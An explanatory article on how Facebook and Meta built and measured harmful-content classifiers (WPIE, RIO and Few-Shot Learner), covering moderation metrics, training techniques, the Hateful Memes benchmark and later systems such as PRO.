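# Facebook's harmful-content classifiers: Whole Post Integrity Embeddings, Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer and Few-Shot Learner

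## How Facebook finds rule-breaking posts and measures the result

Facebook, whose parent company took the name Meta in October 2021, publishes Community Standards that forbid hate speech, nudity, drug sales, incitement to violence and much else. Users upload billions of posts, pictures and videos a day, too many for any workforce to read, so the company relies on classifiers, which are machine-learning models that score how likely a post is to break a given rule. Internally, the company calls this work "integrity" and a post that breaks the rules "violating content".

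Between 2019 and 2021 the company announced three systems meant to improve its classifiers. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, announced Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE) on 13 November 2019 in Facebook's *Community Standards report* (2019). WPIE gives classifiers one description of a post's text and pictures together. Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer (RIO) followed on 19 November 2020, in Facebook's *Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020) and a companion post by Schroepfer, *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020). RIO uses measurements from the live platform to guide the choice of training examples. On 8 December 2021 the company, by then Meta, announced Few-Shot Learner (FSL) in Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021). FSL is for enforcing a new rule using a written description and few or no labelled examples.

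### From upload to appeal

In its early years Facebook filtered posts by keyword, and people judged whatever the filters or users flagged. It began using AI to pick out prohibited images in 2015, and a year later the AI was flagging more offensive photos than users were, according to *Facebook's CTO Is at War With Bad Content*, a 2020 IEEE Spectrum interview with Schroepfer.

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes the process that grew out of this. All eight authors worked at Facebook, but a footnote says the survey is not meant to describe how Facebook tackles integrity. That caveat matters less because the later version in *Communications of the ACM* labels its diagram of the process "Enforcing integrity at Facebook".

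When a user uploads a photo with a caption, automated systems scan it in the fraction of a second before anyone else can see it, and classifiers score it against the various rules. If a score is very high, the platform may delete the post at once. If a score is lower but still suspicious, the post goes to paid reviewers. While it waits, the platform may demote it, placing it lower in other people's feeds so that fewer of them see it. The platform removes the post if several reviewers agree that it breaks the rule. A user's report can also send a post to the reviewers, whatever its scores.

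Facebook instead sends suspected misinformation to outside fact-checkers certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. It can also check a post again after the post passes the first scan. Halevy and colleagues give the example of a post that has drawn 15 disbelieving or fact-checking comments in its first 1,000 views. The comments are evidence that the post is a hoax, and a mistake would do more harm as its audience grows.

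The classifier only predicts whether a post breaks the rules, and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. When Facebook introduced RIO, it described this split as a weakness because the engineers who built classifiers worked only on improving predictions, which does not always reduce the number of people who see harmful posts.

If the platform removes the photo, its owner gets a notice and can usually ask for another review. According to Meta's *Appealed content*, the post stays hidden during that review. If the reviewer agrees with the removal, the post stays down; otherwise, another reviewer makes the final decision. Meta offers no appeal for the most dangerous categories, such as child exploitation imagery, and acknowledges that it cannot always review every request during busy periods.

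Meta has since changed parts of this process. According to the digital-rights group SMEX, Meta said in January 2025 that it would keep removing the most serious and illegal content without waiting for reports, but would act on less harmful violations only after a user reported them. AI has also taken over more of the reviewing, and did half of it by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The three systems date from before these changes, when classifiers looked for nearly every kind of violation and people decided most borderline cases.

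### Why the bar for deletion is high

A platform acts on a post when the classifier's score exceeds a chosen threshold. Schroepfer told reporters in November 2020 that Facebook usually sets its thresholds very high, so that "when in doubt, it doesn't take an action". He said the threshold depends on the kind of content, according to Engadget's *Facebook hopes its new AI moderation tools can further counter hate speech*. He described it as quite high for hate speech, because the company would rather not take down innocent posts by mistake, and quite low for spammy advertisements, but gave no numbers for either.

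Hate speech is hard to remove automatically because the posts most easily mistaken for it often come from its targets. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that a lower bar for automatic removal would catch people who describe hate speech they have suffered or who condemn it. Even copies of a known bad image are risky to delete automatically, because someone may repost the image with the words "this is wrong", which reverses its meaning but barely changes the model's input.

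Any search for something rare can produce more false alarms than correct matches, which is another reason for caution about deleting everything a classifier flags. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 posts, 1,000 break a rule. A classifier that flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest would correctly flag 990 posts and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 9% of its 10,980 flags would be correct.

Raising the threshold increases that share, but the classifier then misses more violating posts. Suppose that at a stricter setting the same classifier catches only 600 of the violating posts but wrongly flags only 60 innocent ones. Now 91% of its flags are right, but 400 violating posts stay up. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once. That requires a classifier that separates the two groups more cleanly, which WPIE, RIO and FSL were each supposed to help produce.

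Facebook eases the trade-off by using more than one threshold. Halevy and colleagues write that machine learning for integrity has to lean towards catching too much and leave the final decision to reviewers. That is compatible with Schroepfer's "when in doubt", which seems to point the other way, if a high threshold governs deletion and a lower one governs review. Rosen describes much the same system, in which Facebook removes a post when it is confident and demotes it or looks more closely when it is not. The lower threshold gives reviewers more work. In the first version of the example, they must read eleven posts to find one that breaks the rule. At a billion posts a day, that would mean about 11 million flags, or more than 700 a day for each of the 15,000 reviewers Facebook had in 2020.

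### Four ways of counting

Facebook's preferred measure of success is prevalence, the share of all content views that are of violating content. The company estimates it by having people label the content in a random sample of views, so a post that a million people see is a million times more likely to appear in the sample than a post that one person sees. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. By this measure, removing a post before anyone has seen it is worth more than removing it after it has spread. Prevalence also counts all failures together, whether a violating post was found too late, was still waiting for review, was wrongly cleared or was never noticed.

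Prevalence counts a view of a mildly offensive post the same as a view of a horrifying one, and a view by a bystander the same as a view by the person under attack. A single worldwide average can also hide a country where prevalence is much higher. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019) reports that an outside advisory group set up by Facebook judged the metric sound but asked for regional figures. Prevalence is also hard to measure for rare harms. If 5 views in 10,000 are violating, a sample of 10,000 views will hold about five of them, but chance alone could easily make it two or eight. Halevy and colleagues say that the prevalence of child abuse, which is far rarer, cannot be measured and that a proxy has to be used instead.

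The estimate also depends on the people who label the sample. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, which it also owns, to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. According to the same report, Meta has begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same rule-breaking posts as the models used for enforcement, the estimate will not count them.

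The proactive rate is easier to misread because it leaves out violating posts that Meta didn't act on. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines it as the number of pieces of content the company found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by all the content it acted on. If a platform removes 100 of 1,000 violating posts, 97 of them before a report, its proactive rate is 97%, even though 900 violating posts are still up. Halevy and colleagues describe the metric more loosely, as the percentage of violating content that algorithms found first, and add that it compares what the system finds with what it misses. Meta's published formula doesn't include what the system misses, and Rosen wrote that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

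A single wave of crude spam can raise the proactive rate without any improvement in detection. The definition has also changed. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, until late 2022 a post counted as proactive if the company's systems detected it first, even if a user reported it before the company acted. Every proactive rate published around the three announcements uses this older, more generous definition, although Meta says the change made little difference to the totals.

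Automatic deletions are posts the platform removed without human review. Their number shows how much work the classifiers take off reviewers. It doesn't measure whether the deletions were correct or whether anyone would have seen the posts, and the platform could quickly raise it by lowering the threshold for deletion.

Appeal figures come closest to a count of Facebook's mistakes. They show how many of its decisions people contest and how many of those the company reverses. But many people never appeal, and they may have reasons other than agreeing with the decision. Meta's *Restored content* warns that reversals can also overstate errors, because the company sometimes restores posts that it was right to remove at the time, for instance when a malicious link later becomes harmless. The figures are also incomplete for the period most relevant to this report. During the pandemic, Meta often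 let people register disagreement without promising a second review, and it left those cases out of its appeal figures from the first quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2022.

None of these four numbers measures the share of the platform's actions that are correct, as the worked example does. The advisory group asked for accuracy figures in 2019, but Meta began publishing one only in 2025. Meta calls it enforcement precision, which Social Media Today quotes it as defining as "the percentage of correct removals out of all removals". Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook. That figure covers removals after the whole process, including human review, so it doesn't show how accurate any one classifier is, let alone one from 2019 or 2020.

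### Why classifiers were slow to build

Until about 2019, most of Facebook's classifiers each did one small job. One checked photos for nudity, another checked them for violence, and a separate set read the text of the post or its comments. There were also separate models for different languages. Schroepfer told IEEE Spectrum that the system would first identify a post as Spanish, for example, and then send it to the Spanish hate-speech model. Halevy and colleagues write that social-media companies also typically formed a separate team for each category of violation as it came to light.

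Using a separate classifier for each rule and language would require 400 text classifiers to cover ten rules in forty languages, plus others for images. Meta's *The shift to generalized AI to better identify violating content* (2021) lists the computing power and maintenance required as drawbacks, and says that building separate classifiers for each new market typically took months. Most of the delay came from the need for labelled data. Such a classifier learns from examples that people have marked as violating or acceptable, and Meta said it needed thousands, "if not millions", of them for each new type of content. Hate speech and nudity are common enough to supply that many examples, but human trafficking and newly started rumours are not. Separate models also don't share what they learn, so training one on plenty of Spanish hate speech doesn't help another that has too few examples of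 Spanish bullying.

Facebook, like the rest of the field, reduced the need for labelled examples by splitting training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, engineers take a huge quantity of ordinary text, hide some of the words and train the model to fill them in. Given "The cat _ on _ mat", it should produce "sat" and "the". The text doesn't need labelling because the hidden words are the answers, and a model that gets good at this has learned a lot about how language works. In the second stage, fine-tuning, engineers train the same model further on labelled examples of one task, such as spotting hate speech. It needs fewer of these examples than a model that hasn't been pretrained.

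Pretraining can also cover many languages. XLM-R, a Facebook model pretrained on text in 100 languages, was only about 1.5% less accurate on average than models specialised in a single language, according to Halevy and colleagues. Training it on English examples could improve detection in languages with few examples.

Such a model converts each post into an embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Training places posts with similar meanings close together, even if they share no words. A classifier for a particular rule can then be quite small, because it only has to learn which regions of the coordinate space contain violations. Several classifiers can use the same embedding, and engineers can add a new one without training it to interpret posts from scratch.

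## Representing a whole post and choosing training data

### A harmless caption on a harmless picture

The caption "love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a photo of roses but an insult over a photo of a skunk, though neither the caption nor the skunk photo would concern a reviewer on its own. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) use the skunk version and "look how many people love you" over a picture of a tumbleweed as mild substitutes for real hateful memes.

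Classifiers that score text and pictures separately pass both halves of such a post, and adding their scores together doesn't help. Suppose a system flags any post whose text and image scores total more than a threshold. It should flag the skunk and the tumbleweed with the captions above, and pass the same pictures with the captions swapped, which are odd but not insulting. But the swapped posts contain the same captions and pictures, so the four scores have the same sum. If both insulting posts exceed the threshold, at least one of the swapped posts must exceed it too, whatever the individual scores are.

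In this design, which engineers call late fusion, separate classifiers make predictions and the system combines them at the end. Halevy and colleagues say late fusion is easier to build but ineffective when the meaning depends on a subtle combination of text and picture. In early fusion, one classifier takes in the text and the picture together, so it can learn that a caption matters only beside a certain image.

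Facebook doesn't say in its posts which kind WPIE uses. VentureBeat's report on a November 2020 press briefing describes something in between. WPIE first converts each part of a post into a numerical representation, and fusion models then combine these into embeddings. That would avoid the problem with adding scores, because a representation retains details of the picture that a single score discards.

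The 2019 announcement mentioned a post's picture, text and comments. VentureBeat's list of inputs is much longer:

- images and videos
- titles, body text and comments
- words that appear inside images, and transcribed speech
- user profiles and interactions between users
- context from the web and information from knowledge bases

The last item, outside knowledge, could matter for the skunk because the photo can't show its smell. But two months before the briefing, Halevy and colleagues called incorporating such knowledge an unexplored challenge, so it is unclear how much WPIE could use it.

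Facebook pretrains WPIE on "many dozens" of violation types at once, so what the model learns from a common violation can help it recognize a rare one with few labelled examples. Classifiers for individual rules take WPIE's embeddings as input. Facebook AI's *AI advances to better detect hate speech* (2020) describes hate-speech classifiers that use a "whole entity understanding system" in the same way. The description of this system matches that of WPIE almost word for word, so it is probably WPIE under another name. By then Facebook had also begun pretraining it on whole posts without labels. For text, the company used XLM-R, a multilingual model it had pretrained on 2.5 terabytes of web pages.

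### Focal loss and gradient blending

Facebook names two training techniques in WPIE, both from its own researchers. Focal loss deals with the fact that most posts are easy to recognise as harmless. During training, a model receives a penalty, called the loss, for each example and adjusts itself to reduce the total. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. An easy example still costs a little, and a great many small penalties can outweigh a few large ones. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, were trying to find objects in photographs, where a detector may check 100,000 locations and find something in only a few. They multiplied the usual penalty by an extra factor:

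loss = −(1 − p)^g log p

The setting g controls how strongly the formula discounts easy examples, and 2 worked best in the focal loss paper's experiments. At that setting, the loss for an easy example (p = 0.9) falls from 0.105 to 0.001, while the loss for a hard one (p = 0.1) falls only from 2.30 to 1.87. If a model trains on 999,000 easy posts and 1,000 hard ones like these, focal loss raises the hard posts' share of the total loss from about 2% to 64%, so the model improves mainly by getting those right.

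Focal loss has a drawback when labels are unreliable. A post that a reviewer labelled wrongly also looks hard, so focal loss emphasises it in training. Lin and colleagues point out that their method does the opposite of techniques that protect a model from outliers. Unreliable labels are a risk with hate speech, since even trained annotators reached only "moderate" agreement when they rated memes for Kiela and colleagues.

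Gradient blending addresses a different problem, which Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) describe for video in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* On a collection of clips showing 400 kinds of human action, a network that used only the pictures got 72.6% right. Adding the soundtrack gave the network more information but lowered its accuracy to 71.4%. The larger network overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of its training clips that didn't carry over to new ones. Sound and pictures also overfit at different speeds, so no single training schedule suits both.

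The solution uses separate classifiers for the pictures, the sound and the two combined. Engineers train each one for a while and test it on clips kept out of training. They record how much its loss on those clips fell (G) and how much the gap between that loss and its training loss grew (O). In the final training, they weight each classifier in proportion to G/O². If two classifiers improve equally but one overfits three times as much, it gets a ninth of the other's weight.

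For the action clips, the weights were 0.63 for pictures, 0.014 for sound and 0.356 for the combination, and accuracy rose to 74.7%. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to recognising sounds, the weights were much closer together and it did little better than equal weighting. On Facebook, text is the input most likely to dominate. Halevy and colleagues explain that nearly every post has text but many have no picture, so a model can learn to rely on the words and neglect the image.

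These experiments show that both techniques work on photographs and video. Facebook hasn't announced WPIE's settings or how much either technique improved it.

### Drug sales in 2019

Facebook offered only one result for WPIE, on posts selling drugs. In the first quarter of 2019, it removed about 841,000 of these posts, 84.4% of which it found before any user reported them. In the third quarter, it removed about 4.4 million and found 97.6% before any user reported them.

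The number of drug posts that users reported first fell from about 131,000 at the start of the year to about 106,000. Users' share of the total fell sharply, mostly because Facebook's own finds rose by about 3.6 million. That increase is far larger than the 131,000 posts users had reported first, so most of it must have come from posts that would previously have stayed up, or from a rise in drug posts on the platform. The first explanation is plausible, since people browsing for drugs have little reason to report a seller.

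Even so, the figures don't isolate WPIE's effect. Facebook credited "these new tools" rather than WPIE alone, gave no date for WPIE's introduction and published no comparison with the older classifiers over the same months. A lower threshold or a larger team of reviewers could also have raised removals. The figures also don't show how much Facebook missed, because the removal count and the proactive rate leave out posts that stayed up.

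### Hateful Memes, a public test of the same problem

Outsiders can't test WPIE, but since 2020 they have been able to test other models on the problem it addresses, using the Hateful Memes benchmark. Kiela and colleagues, all at Facebook, built the benchmark from memes in public American groups, which they recreated with licensed stock photos. They left out memes with slurs because a text classifier could catch those without the picture. Where possible, they made two harmless versions of each hateful meme, one with a different picture and one with a different caption. A model that uses only the text will classify the original and the version with a different picture the same way, so it will get one of them wrong.

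The test set has 1,000 memes, half of them hateful, so guessing scores about 50%. In 2020 early fusion generally beat late fusion, although the weakest early-fusion model did slightly worse than late fusion. The best model reached 69.5% in the revised version of the paper. VentureBeat's figure of 64.7% for the same model predates the revision.

Models have since almost closed the gap with people. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% for its ProKDA method, compared with 84.7% for trained annotators in 2020. ProKDA starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model that handles text and images.

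| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only, 2020 | 52.7% | Kiela and colleagues |
| Text only, 2020 | 62.8% | Kiela and colleagues |
| Late fusion, 2020 | 63.2% | Kiela and colleagues |
| Best early fusion, 2020 | 69.5% | Kiela and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without special training, 2026 | 63.4% | Xu and colleagues |
| Same model with ProKDA, 2026 | 83.5% | Xu and colleagues |
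| Trained annotators, 2020 | 84.7% | Kiela and colleagues |

Much of the gain came from the kind of outside knowledge needed to understand the skunk meme. Training the model only to label memes brought it to 75.6%. When Xu and colleagues first trained it on background facts from Wikipedia and how those facts relate to each training meme, the same label training brought it to 81.9%. Extra training on borderline cases produced the rest of the gain.

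Xu and colleagues left out closed models such as OpenAI's, whose safety filters may block discussion of hateful memes, so ProKDA's score doesn't show the best that current AI can do. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested leading general-purpose models from an April 2026 list, but on a different set of 354 memes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 78.8%, though newer models have since replaced it.

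A high score on Hateful Memes may also partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made 5,000 new memes from 500 designs by changing only the group under attack. Models that did well after training on the older benchmarks fell to nearly chance level on the new one. A light adjustment using 500 of the new memes recovered some of the loss, raising scores from the high 40s to between 72 and 75 out of 100. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test ProKDA, but the models that failed were of similar size.

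Near-human accuracy on this test is also far below what a platform needs. If a classifier were right 83.5% of the time on both hateful and harmless posts, and one post in 1,000 were hateful, only about 0.5% of the posts it flagged would be hateful.

### RIO and the gap between predicting and enforcing

Facebook built RIO to choose better training examples. The company pointed out that a classifier could predict well overall by catching hate speech that hardly anyone sees while missing posts that spread widely.

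Suppose that of 1,000 hateful posts, 990 would get 10 views each and 10 would get 100,000 each. One classifier catches 900 of the low-view posts and none of the high-view ones, so it finds 90% of the posts but prevents less than 1% of the views. Another catches 500 low-view posts and all ten high-view ones, so it finds 51% of the posts and prevents more than 99% of the views. An engineer working from a fixed set of labelled posts would choose the first classifier.

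Facebook's proposed remedy was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a reward based on the result, and adjusts what it tries next. RIO is designed to try different ways of building a classifier, including different training examples and kinds of model, and its reward comes from measurements on the live platform. Facebook described the goal as protecting people from seeing hate speech, which suggests the metric is prevalence, but Facebook doesn't name it in its posts.

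Only one of RIO's four parts was running when Facebook announced it. This was the data sampler, which estimates how useful each possible training example would be and picks the ones likely to produce the best classifier. In its companion post, Facebook said RIO let it focus training on hate speech that its live models had missed. The company was still working on the other three:

- a model optimizer, with which engineers would define the range of settings and features to search
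- a "deep reinforced controller", which would propose combinations of training data, features and model design
- a simulator of Facebook's enforcement and ranking systems, which would estimate how each proposal would perform on the live platform

The controller and simulator would make RIO a reinforcement-learning system in the usual sense, because the controller makes proposals and the simulator supplies the reward. According to Facebook's own list of RIO's parts, this was mostly still a plan, although the company wrote that RIO already used bottom-line results to optimise the model "end to end". The working part was also less new than the announcement implied, because six months earlier Facebook AI had already described adjusting its sampling to catch more of the hate speech its classifiers missed.

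Facebook began using RIO at the end of the third quarter of 2020, for the hate-speech classifiers that check everything uploaded to Facebook and Instagram. The enforcement figures published with the announcement cover that quarter, so RIO can have had little effect on them. Facebook said its next report would help it assess the effect. It doesn't appear to have published a research paper on RIO or a result that separates RIO's contribution from that of other changes. One of those changes, made at the same time, was Linformer, a redesigned language model. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in a standard model.

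### Could the reward change what counts as hate speech?

Within weeks, Nathan Lambert worried in *Facebook Case Study*, published in his machine-learning newsletter Interconnects, that reinforcement learning "may just change the definition of hate speech". He complained that Facebook hadn't explained what a live experiment on hate speech would measure. He said a diagram in Facebook's post included advertisement clicks and user responses, which he found bizarre.

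Lambert doesn't explain how the definition would change, but it could change through enforcement. In practice, hate speech on Facebook is whatever the system acts on. If the reward fell whenever users clicked less, a program trained to maximize reward could learn to leave popular hate speech alone, even if the written rule stayed the same.

Facebook's posts partly address Lambert's worry. The stated goal was to reduce how much hate speech people see. If human reviewers measure that by applying the written policy, the reward is tied to their judgement. The data sampler also had limited power to redefine anything, because it chose examples and, as far as Facebook described it, didn't label them. But Facebook also hoped to add other "online reward signals" and didn't say what they would be, so the worry applies more to the system it was planning than to the part it had running.

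Even a reward based purely on views would shift enforcement towards posts that a million people scroll past and away from abuse in a small group where the target is one of twenty readers. Facebook may well want that trade-off, but it would be making it through its choice of metric rather than its published rules.

### Choosing the response instead of the training data

*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Meta system that puts such a reward into practice. Like RIO, the system is based on the view that better detection isn't the real goal. It leaves the classifiers unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to decide what to do about an account they have flagged.

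For each possible response, the system, PRO, predicts how much abuse would follow and how much the response would harm legitimate use. It multiplies the predicted harm by a weight, adds the predicted abuse, and picks the response with the lowest total. Suppose PRO predicts that an account will post 40 spam messages if left alone. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle to stop automated programs, would cut that to 10 but block one genuine post. Disabling the account would stop all the spam but block six genuine posts. If blocking a genuine post counts as five times as bad as allowing a spam message, the totals are 40, 15 and 30, and PRO chooses the CAPTCHA. If the two count equally, the totals are 40, 11 and 6, and PRO disables the account. A controller adjusts the weights to keep the harm within limits the company sets, and PRO keeps trying different responses in case abusers adapt.

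In 2023, Meta tested PRO against scraping, the automated copying of users' data. It randomly assigned flagged accounts either to PRO or to the existing hand-written rules and used the same classifiers for both groups. This isolates the effect of choosing responses differently, whereas Facebook's figures for WPIE and RIO don't isolate the effect of either system. Scraping fell by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no statistically significant harm to legitimate use. The difference is largely due to the rules PRO replaced. Instagram's old rule disabled any account that scored above a threshold, while Facebook's rules were more refined. Meta had also spent less effort tuning PRO on Facebook.

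PRO also adapted without engineers intervening. When some scrapers learned to get past a new warning screen, PRO cut its use of the screen from 13% of cases to 4%. When a bug trapped users in an identity check, PRO stopped choosing that check within two days.

One aim of PRO is to limit any fall in the number of days people use the platform. Meta has therefore put a measure of user activity into an enforcement system's reward, much as Lambert feared, although here its purpose is to detect wrongly punished users. Using this measure is also safer for scraping than it would be for hate speech, because analysts can identify much scraping from technical traces in the server logs. Deciding whether a post is hateful takes human judgement, which makes it harder to notice if the reward is making enforcement depart from the rule.

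Wilson and colleagues presented PRO at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 and called it the first application of reinforcement learning to reducing abuse. That claim is hard to reconcile with Facebook's description of RIO nearly five years earlier, unless they were counting only published research or regarded training a classifier as a separate problem. They present PRO as a new system, not as RIO's successor.

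## Enforcing a new rule with few examples

Classifiers built with WPIE and RIO need labelled examples of the content they detect, and a newly written rule has hardly any. In 2021, Meta wanted to find posts that might discourage people from getting a COVID-19 vaccine, such as "Vaccine or DNA changer?", but few labelled posts used that kind of language. Meta tried to make up for the missing examples by giving its Few-Shot Learner (FSL) the rule itself.

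### How FSL uses a written rule

Meta trained FSL first on billions of examples of general text, then on posts it had labelled over the years, and finally on a condensed text explaining the new policy. Meta now describes the labelled posts as violating and borderline content. At launch it called them "integrity-specific data", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta's prototype moderation AI only needs a few examples of bad behavior*.

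The "few" in the system's name therefore refers only to examples of the new rule. Before FSL receives that rule, it has already learned from years of Meta's decisions about older rules, so it should do best on new rules that resemble those.

When FSL checks a post, its input has up to three parts. One is the post itself, including text, images and links, in a form that builds on WPIE. Another is information about the policy, such as its definition. The last is a set of labelled posts that serve as demonstrations, if Meta has any. Engineers can use the system in three ways:

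- **Zero-shot:** FSL gets a description of the policy and no examples.
- **Few-shot with demonstration:** FSL gets the description and fewer than 50 examples.
- **Low-shot with fine-tuning:** engineers train FSL further on a small number of examples.

FSL connects a post with a rule through entailment, the relation between two texts when the truth of the first makes the second true. Engadget's example is that "The President was assassinated" entails "the President is dead". Meta gives the example of a post that reads "I love your ethnic group. JK. You should all be six feet underground". FSL pairs the post with the sentence "This is hate speech" and judges whether that sentence follows from the post. A model that judges only whether the post sounds positive or negative could be misled by its opening words.

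The model has to learn to treat the added sentence as a judgment about the post, because a hateful joke doesn't strictly entail a statement about itself. Once it has learned this, engineers can change the rule by changing the sentence. An entailment model's task is always to decide whether one text entails another, so it can reuse what it learned from earlier pairs of texts, whereas an ordinary classifier needs a new final layer, trained from scratch, for each new task.

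The drawback is extra computation. In the basic version of the method, the model processes a post once for every description, so checking it against 40 rules takes 40 passes, while an ordinary classifier with 40 outputs needs only one. Processing posts and descriptions separately and comparing the results would avoid most of the repetition, but Meta hasn't explained how FSL handles this.

### Testing the method on hate speech

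Meta's evidence for the entailment method comes from a research paper on a simpler system. In *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021) tested their method, EFL, on 18 standard language tasks. They used RoBERTa-large, a text-only model with 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI's GPT-3 could already learn from examples placed in its input, but it had 175 billion parameters, which made it expensive to train and run.

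Wang and colleagues first trained RoBERTa-large on a public collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. They then fine-tuned it for each task, usually with eight examples per class. Results from so few examples depend heavily on the selection, so they repeated each experiment with five random selections and averaged the scores.

One task was to separate hateful or offensive tweets from harmless ones. Always guessing the more common class would be right for 66.8% of the 3,000 test tweets. The table shows how the trained models did.

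| Labelled tweets used for training | Ordinary fine-tuning | EFL | EFL without the entailment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (8 per class) | 70.0% | 76.6% | 71.2% |
| 32 (16 per class) | 81.2% | 86.7% | 84.1% |
| 64 (32 per class) | 88.0% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| 3,000 (full training set) | 94.3% | 95.1% | – |

With 16 labelled tweets, EFL beat ordinary fine-tuning by 6.6 points but still misjudged nearly one tweet in four. Labelling another 16 tweets improved EFL by about ten points, a larger gain than switching from ordinary fine-tuning to EFL had given. With 64 tweets, EFL's advantage almost disappeared, and the version without the entailment training did best. The method is therefore most useful in the first days of a rule, when a platform has almost no examples, but a classifier built that early makes many mistakes.

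Accuracy also depended on the label's wording. With 16 training tweets, "It is hate speech" gave the 76.6% in the table, "This tweet contains hate speech" gave 82.6%, and "This tweet contains offensive words" gave 83.2%. Wang and colleagues could compare these wordings because they had 3,000 labelled test tweets. A team with a new rule and only a few examples couldn't reliably tell which wording was best.

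The researchers also tried a deliberately unsuitable label, "It is peace and love", and got 74.3%. This was only 2.3 points below the score for "It is hate speech" and higher than ordinary fine-tuning, although results with this label varied the most between selections of tweets. The model had evidently learned from the 16 examples to attach the wrong description to the right tweets, so a good score in this experiment doesn't show that it understood the description. A zero-shot system has no examples from which to learn such a correction, and Meta published no accuracy figure for FSL's zero-shot mode.

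Meta's announcement also repeated the paper's headline result, that the method beat earlier few-shot methods by 12% on average and by up to 55%. In the body of the paper, the average gain over 15 tasks is 8.2%. The higher average probably includes a second technique, which creates extra training examples by deleting, reordering or replacing words. Adding it raised EFL's average score from 79.5 to 82.2, about 12% above the 73.5 of LM-BFF, a leading earlier method. The 55% matches the gain over LM-BFF on SNLI, which tests entailment, nearly the same task as EFL's extra training. On the tweets, EFL's gain over LM-BFF was about 8%, from 71.0% to 76.6%.

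Engadget attributed the 12% and 55% gains to FSL, but Wang and colleagues measured them on EFL. EFL reads only text and, as they acknowledge, still needs fine-tuning for each task. Meta says FSL also handles images and doesn't require fine-tuning. It doesn't explain how FSL can avoid fine-tuning when one of its training stages is devoted to the new policy's text. The EFL results support the idea behind FSL but don't measure how well FSL itself works.

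### What Meta reported from Facebook and Instagram

Meta said FSL could adapt to a new kind of harmful content "within weeks instead of months". It said it had used FSL, for example, to look for misleading or sensationalised posts likely to discourage vaccination, and to improve an existing classifier for posts that come close to inciting violence, such as "Does that guy need all of his teeth?"

Only the vaccine case resembles enforcing a new rule that has no classifier. In the incitement case, FSL filled gaps in a system that already had training data. Meta didn't say which of the three modes it used in either case, how many examples it supplied, or how long the work took.

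Both cases also involve posts whose meaning depends on what the reader infers. A question about someone's teeth could be a threat or an ordinary question about dentistry, and the words alone may not show which. Meta said traditional systems might miss these posts, but it did not say how many innocent questions FSL flagged along with them.

Meta said it ran A/B tests, which give the new system to only one of two comparable groups, as in the PRO trial. It also said it compared the prevalence of these kinds of content before and after introducing FSL, and reported that FSL helped reduce it. The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence, because prevalence would have fallen anyway if, for example, vaccine rumours were already fading.

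Meta didn't make clear which comparison produced the result, and it didn't publish the size of the reduction or of the tests. In *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content*, Meta also attributed a fall in hate speech partly to FSL and partly to its existing classifiers and changes to News Feed.

Meta also said FSL worked in more than 100 languages, but it may not have worked equally well in all of them, and Meta was still planning tests in languages with little labelled data. The EFL paper shows how much results can vary. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model on a few English examples and tested it on translated text. Across seven tasks, EFL averaged 80.7%, compared with 61.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the hateful tweets it reached only 72.9%, about six points better than always guessing the more common class. Translated tweets may also be easier to classify than real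 ones, since they don't contain the slang and coded insults particular to each language.

Meta hoped FSL would help people write rules as well as enforce them. A policy team could run a draft definition through FSL and review the posts it flagged, including those that almost broke the rule. If the draft caught jokes or news reports, the team could revise it before training reviewers. Meta predicted this would shorten the time from framing a policy to enforcing it "by orders of magnitude". Going from months to weeks is a much smaller improvement, roughly fourfold if each month becomes a week.

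Facebook wrote that AI was still far from being able to read dozens of pages of policy and immediately work out how to enforce them.

### Can newer models follow a written policy?

Today's general-purpose models can take in a whole policy, so researchers can test that ambition directly. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 26,000 words in Meta's policies and 3,000 in those of Bluesky, a smaller social network. They gave several models Bluesky's policy and asked them to judge 4,000 posts that the researchers had also labelled.

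On posts chosen at random, Google's Gemini 3.5 did best. It caught 67% of the unsafe posts, and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. Bluesky's own system caught only 12%, but all its flags were correct. Majumdar and colleagues combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. Gemini scored 0.60 and Bluesky 0.22. Bluesky's score is low partly because its system flags posts cautiously, as Facebook did when it set its thresholds for deletion. Gemini would be more useful for finding posts to review than for deleting posts automatically, since nearly half its flags were wrong.

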